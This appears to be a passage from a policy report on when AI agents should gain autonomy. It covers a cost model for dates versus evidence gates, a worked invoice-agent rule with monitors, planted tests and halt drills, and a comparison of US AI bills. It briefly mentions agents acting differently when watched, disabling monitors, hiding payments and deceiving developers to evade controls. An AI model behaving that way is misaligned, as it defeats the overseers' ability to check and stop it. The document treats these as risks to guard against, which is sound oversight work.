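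Even three million tests would be enough only if the agent behaved the same way whether or not a reviewer was present. If it can tell the difference, more tests of the same kind add very little. This is why the frameworks' capability thresholds are more developed than anything they have for trust, and why OpenAI learned so much from its accidents, which happened in conditions nobody had designed to test whether an agent could be trusted.

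A company can partly avoid the problem by testing the safeguard instead of the agent. It can confirm that the bank refuses any transfer above a set amount, even if it cannot establish that the invoice agent will never try to empty the account. It can also test the monitor with planted payments, or order a halt and time how long the agent keeps running. These tests have clear results, and the company can repeat them every week. At OpenAI in September, the monitor and the person watching it both did their jobs within 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown, which a drill could have checked, failed.

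## How can dates and evidence be combined?

Dates and tests fail in different ways, so a plan can use one to compensate for the other's failures. A simple cost model shows roughly how much a planner gains by using both.

### What a wrong date costs

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive at an unknown time *T*, and a government wants restrictions in force when it does. Each month of restrictions before *T* causes a loss *E*, in forgone products and slower research. Each month without restrictions after *T* causes a loss *L*, in harm or the risk of harm. If restrictions start on a fixed date *d*, the expected loss is *E* times the average number of months too early plus *L* times the average number of months too late.

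Moving the date back by one day saves a day of *E* if the capability has still not arrived, and costs a day of *L* if it has. At the best date these two effects balance:

*E* × P(*T* > *d*) = *L* × P(*T* < *d*), so P(*T* < *d*) = *E*/(*E* + *L*)

If having safeguards ready a month late is as harmful as having them ready a month early, the government should choose the median forecast of when the capability will arrive. If a month late is nine times as harmful, it should choose a date with only a 10% chance that the capability arrives before then. The early end of a forecaster's range therefore matters more than the median for planning safeguards.

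This example uses invented numbers. The median forecast for arrival is 24 months away. The forecast is lognormal with a sigma of 0.6, meaning that the logarithm of *T* follows a bell curve. That gives a 10% chance of arrival before about month 11 and a 10% chance after about month 52. Because *L* is nine times *E*, the best fixed date is the earlier of these two points, 24 × e^(−0.6 × 1.28), or about month 11.

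| Rule for starting the restrictions | Expected cost, in units of *E* |
|---|---|
| Fixed date at the median, month 24 | 46 |
| Best fixed date, month 11 | 20 |
| Evidence gate that always detects arrival one month late | 9 |
| Evidence gate that detects one arrival in five 13 months late, and the rest one month late | 31 |
| The same unreliable gate with a backstop date at month 18 | 17.5 |

The median date produces a large loss because the restrictions start about four months too late on average, which accounts for 37 of the 46. A gate that is always one month late produces a loss of one month of *L*, or 9. The unreliable gate's loss is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 117, or about 31, which is worse than choosing a good date. The backstop limits the damage from missed arrivals, but it starts the restrictions too early whenever the capability takes more than 18 months, which accounts for about 12 of the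 remaining 17.5.

If the gate always detected arrival after one month, adding a backstop would raise the loss from 9 to 15, but the backstop lowers the loss once the gate misses more than about 6% of arrivals. The exact date matters much less than it does for a rule with no test. In this example, any backstop between month 12 and month 24 gives a loss between 17 and 20, whereas moving a fixed date from month 11 to month 24 more than doubles the loss. For planners who distrust their forecasts, this is probably the best reason to combine a date with a test.

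The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that harm builds up steadily, although a single stolen AI model or engineered virus could do most of the damage in a week. Raising *L* to 99 times *E* moves the best fixed date to month 6, but no one knows the true ratio. The model also assumes that the rule does not affect when the capability arrives, but restrictions may delay it, or companies may hurry to finish before the restrictions start.

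### Evidence that comes before the danger

An evidence gate can respond to a warning before the capability arrives. In the example, a warning three months before arrival gives a loss of 3, while detecting arrival one month late gives a loss of 9. Any warning less than nine months early gives a smaller loss than the late detection, but a warning two years early gives a larger loss than the best fixed date.

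Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose such warnings. Experts list the milestones that might lead to a given event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows serve as the warnings. This has an advantage over surveys that ask only for dates, which can show that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds. Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype, and such a map can easily omit the path that AI development actually takes.

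A plan can also use several triggers and act on whichever comes first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build human-level AI. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

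Which of these triggers comes first depends on the pace of progress. If better algorithms alone made training six times as efficient each year, effective compute would double about every 4.6 months, so quarterly reports would usually come first. If progress suddenly became three times as fast, effective compute would double before the next quarterly report was due. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a wide buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that would stop the project. Otherwise, leaders might first hear of a danger on the day they had to act on it.

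### Tighten by date, loosen by evidence

The best fixed date is different when the restrictions already exist and *T* is the unknown time at which it becomes safe to lift them. Acting too early is then the worse mistake, so the best date has a 90% chance of being no earlier than *T*. With the same invented numbers, that date is month 52 and the expected loss is about 42, twice that of the best date for tightening.

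Relying on evidence works much better here. A test that confirms safety one month late results in a loss of 1, and one that is 13 months late results in a loss of 13. A test that opens the gate 13 months too soon results in a loss of 117, so planners should accept slow tests but not lenient ones. Even a test that opened the gate that early one time in five, and was otherwise a month late, would have an average loss of no more than about 24.

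Rules may tighten automatically on a set date, but loosening them should require evidence. The American ban on dumping untreated hazardous waste worked this way. Setting an earliest date for loosening rules is consistent with this principle because it can only delay the change.

The asymmetry depends on *L* being larger than *E*, which is not always true. Lockdown was so expensive that ministers in England could not treat waiting as nearly free. An AI agent that repairs software flaws is another doubtful case, since criminals may exploit a flaw while the agent waits for a person to approve the repair. Planners should estimate *L* and *E* for each use of AI before deciding whether a date should speed up or delay autonomy.

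The most obvious objection is that some gates will never open. People are more likely to blame regulators for an accident than for blocking a useful service, so regulators can keep asking for more tests. The United States still has no general rule for long drone flights. In the model, ten years of unnecessary waiting produces a loss of 120, about as much as opening a gate 13 months too soon. A review date reduces this problem without opening the gate by default. On that date, the judge has to publish a decision and name any missing evidence, which makes it harder to keep asking for more.

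Companies will also try to game the rule. They can repeat a test until they pass, choose an easy month for it, or train a model on similar questions. An outside judge who picks the cases and limits the number of attempts can prevent much of this. Dropping the tests would not solve the problem, because companies can game dates too, as the European exemption for systems already on sale shows.

Lawyers and investors object to uncertainty, which was one reason the EU chose fixed dates for its high-risk rules. A backstop reduces the uncertainty because a company knows the latest day on which the restrictions can start and can prepare for it, though it might have to comply sooner. A minimum notice period of, say, 60 days would help companies prepare for an earlier start, except in emergencies. Uncertainty about loosening the restrictions is easier to defend, because a company whose product depends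 on a permission it does not yet have is taking a commercial risk.

Competitors who do not wait are the hardest problem. A company bears all of *E* when it holds back, but the public bears most of *L*. In the example, a company that bore only a ninth of *L* would consider the two mistakes equally bad and choose month 24, which raises the total loss to everyone from 20 to 46. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun's account of the same tension inside Anthropic. Some employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that rivals would stop. Amodei rejected the idea and told them the company could pace itself without harming itself, though on 30 November he announced the six-week delay. A law that applied to every company in a market would change the incentives, but it would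 not bind a foreign rival, whatever dates and tests were chosen.

### One transition in full

The company with the invoice agent can illustrate a complete rule. Suppose it makes 100,000 payments a year, or about 400 each working day. The agent proposes payments from 1 January 2027, and a person approves each one. The company wants the agent to work unsupervised eventually, after a period of spot checks. The numbers below are also invented, and a company with more to lose would need stricter ones.

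| Part of the rule | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Earliest dates | 1 March 2028 for spot checks of one payment in twenty; 1 June 2028 for unsupervised work |
| Accuracy | No more than three errors in 8,000 of the agent's 2027 proposals, chosen at random |
| Fraud | The agent pays none of 300 false invoices planted among real ones |
| Monitor | It catches at least 196 of 200 planted forbidden actions |
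| Hard limits | The bank refuses every test payment above $10,000 or to an account not on an approved list |
| Halt | Payments stop within 60 seconds in all of ten unannounced drills |
| Judge | An outside auditor, who chooses the samples and planted cases |
| Review date | 1 September 2028, then every six months |
| If evidence is missing | A person keeps approving every payment |
| Expiry | Permission to work unsupervised ends after 12 months unless the agent passes again |

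The earliest date for spot checks is late enough for the evidence to include the year-end rush. Suppliers usually take 60 days to notice a wrong payment, so mistakes made on 31 December may not appear until the end of February. The three months of spot checks allow for the same 60 days, plus a month to study the results. They also provide the company's only evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody approves its payments first.

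The accuracy test counts errors in what the agent proposed, before any reviewer corrected it. Three errors in 8,000 payments mean, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. An agent that makes one error in 5,000 payments has a 92% chance of passing, while one that makes one in 1,000 has a 4% chance. If the company could try four times with fresh samples, the less accurate agent's chance of passing would rise to about 16%. The rule should therefore allow only two attempts a year, and the second only after the company has found and fixed a cause of the failure.

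With no failures in 300 planted invoices, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent would pay fewer than about 1% of similar ones. If fraudsters send 200 false invoices a year, perhaps two will get through, costing at most $20,000. The agent might recognise the planted invoices as a test, and a cleverer fraud may still fool it, so the rule also relies on the bank's limits. The agent must not be able to edit the list of approved accounts.

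The auditor should report to the board, because the finance department saves money if the agent passes. Its fee should be the same whatever it finds. The company may keep the approvals even if the agent passes, but it may not remove them if the agent fails. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar on a much larger scale, a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. The people who measure the risks would work separately from those who manage them.

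By the review date, the auditor must publish a pass, a fail or a finding that there is not enough evidence. If the auditor publishes nothing, the agent gains no new autonomy, so the company has no reason to withhold bad results or delay the tests. Any autonomy the agent does gain has an expiry date. If nobody retests the agent by then, that autonomy ends, and managers can plan for this because they know the date in advance.

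Approvals return at once, without a meeting, if any of the following happens:

- The agent tries to raise its spending limit, change the approved list, disable the monitor or hide a payment.
- A halt drill fails, or the monitor is offline for more than an hour.
- Suppliers and staff find more than 15 wrong payments from a single month.

An agent at the limit of one error in 1,000 would make about eight errors a month and exceed 15 in about 1% of months, so false alarms should be rare. After any of these events, the agent has to pass all the tests again.

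The company can return to human approval only if it still has people who can do the work. At two minutes per payment, 400 payments a day take about 13 hours, so it has to keep at least two people who can resume approvals the next morning. They can do other jobs in the meantime, but they need regular practice. If the company dismisses its reviewers on the day the gate opens, the decision will be very hard to reverse, even though its rules still allow it.

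AI developers release new models every few months, and a year of evidence about one model is only weak evidence about its successor. The company using the model can keep the old one in charge while the new one processes the same invoices without paying them. Collecting 8,000 proposals this way takes 20 working days, and the auditor can repeat the planted tests in the same month. The new model will not have handled a year-end rush, so the company might bring back spot checks each December. If the developer withdraws the old model before the new one passes, a person approves every payment until it does.

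This company loses little by waiting, since six months of unnecessary approvals take up about a year of one person's work. An AI company deciding whether its agents may run research unsupervised would lose far more by waiting, and it could do far more damage by going ahead too soon. It could still use the same rule, with limits on computing power and network access in place of the bank's limits. But the accuracy test would be much harder to write, because it can take months to find out whether a piece of research was good.

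### The triggers in three US bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress were considering several ways to combine dates and evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act appeared in November. According to Targeted News Service, three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

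| Bill | Who evaluates | What a model has to pass | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None directly, though it names self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None directly |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release | The government could set them |

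MONITOR comes closest to the rule that restrictions should be loosened only with evidence, because an advanced model stays unreleased until someone approves it. But MONITOR's check applies only at release, and requiring a licence to sell a model would not have prevented the July breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. SAFE AI also covers internal use.

FRONTIER relies more on thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the original July version, which would have required any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The strictest duties would have applied to "very large" developers, those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending, or roughly five companies. Revenue and spending are harder to disguise than test scores, and better algorithms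 do not make financial thresholds obsolete as quickly as compute thresholds. But financial thresholds measure a company's size, and a small company with a stolen model could be just as dangerous.

The July version also gave the regulator 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). American agencies have often missed such deadlines, so it matters what companies may do if the rules are late. The same summary defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls outside a test. These would make good conditions for going back a stage. The regulator could step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill. That trigger comes very late, so it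 avoids any *E* but allows a long period of *L*.

SAFE AI is the most interesting of the three because it would act on the pace of development. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit the computing power and other inputs behind them. It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could use these powers to set gates, but someone would still have to write the tests for passing them.

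The bill's biggest problem is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. This partly resembles the last row of the cost example, an evidence gate with a backstop at month 18. But the sponsors intend the emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a model that was quietly speeding up AI research might not qualify until much later. If the emergency power missed every such case, only the fixed date at month 18 would remain, which has a cost of about 27 in the example.

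The real forecasts are also much earlier than the invented one. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, which is very unlikely for a discussion draft, most of it would take effect in July 2028, later than both OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and the AI Futures Project's forecast. The regulator does need time to write standards, as the delays in Europe show, but Congress could fill the gap with an interim rule. From the day the law passed, each company would have to follow its own published safety framework or face penalties, until the government's standards replaced it. Companies have already written these frameworks, so they would know what to do. Some would weaken them before the law passed, but the bill could prevent that by using the versions in force on the day its sponsors introduced it.

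States may move sooner. On 18 November a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for powers to cap self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on it from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

An order to stop or go back works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests that regular drills would make that requirement far more useful.
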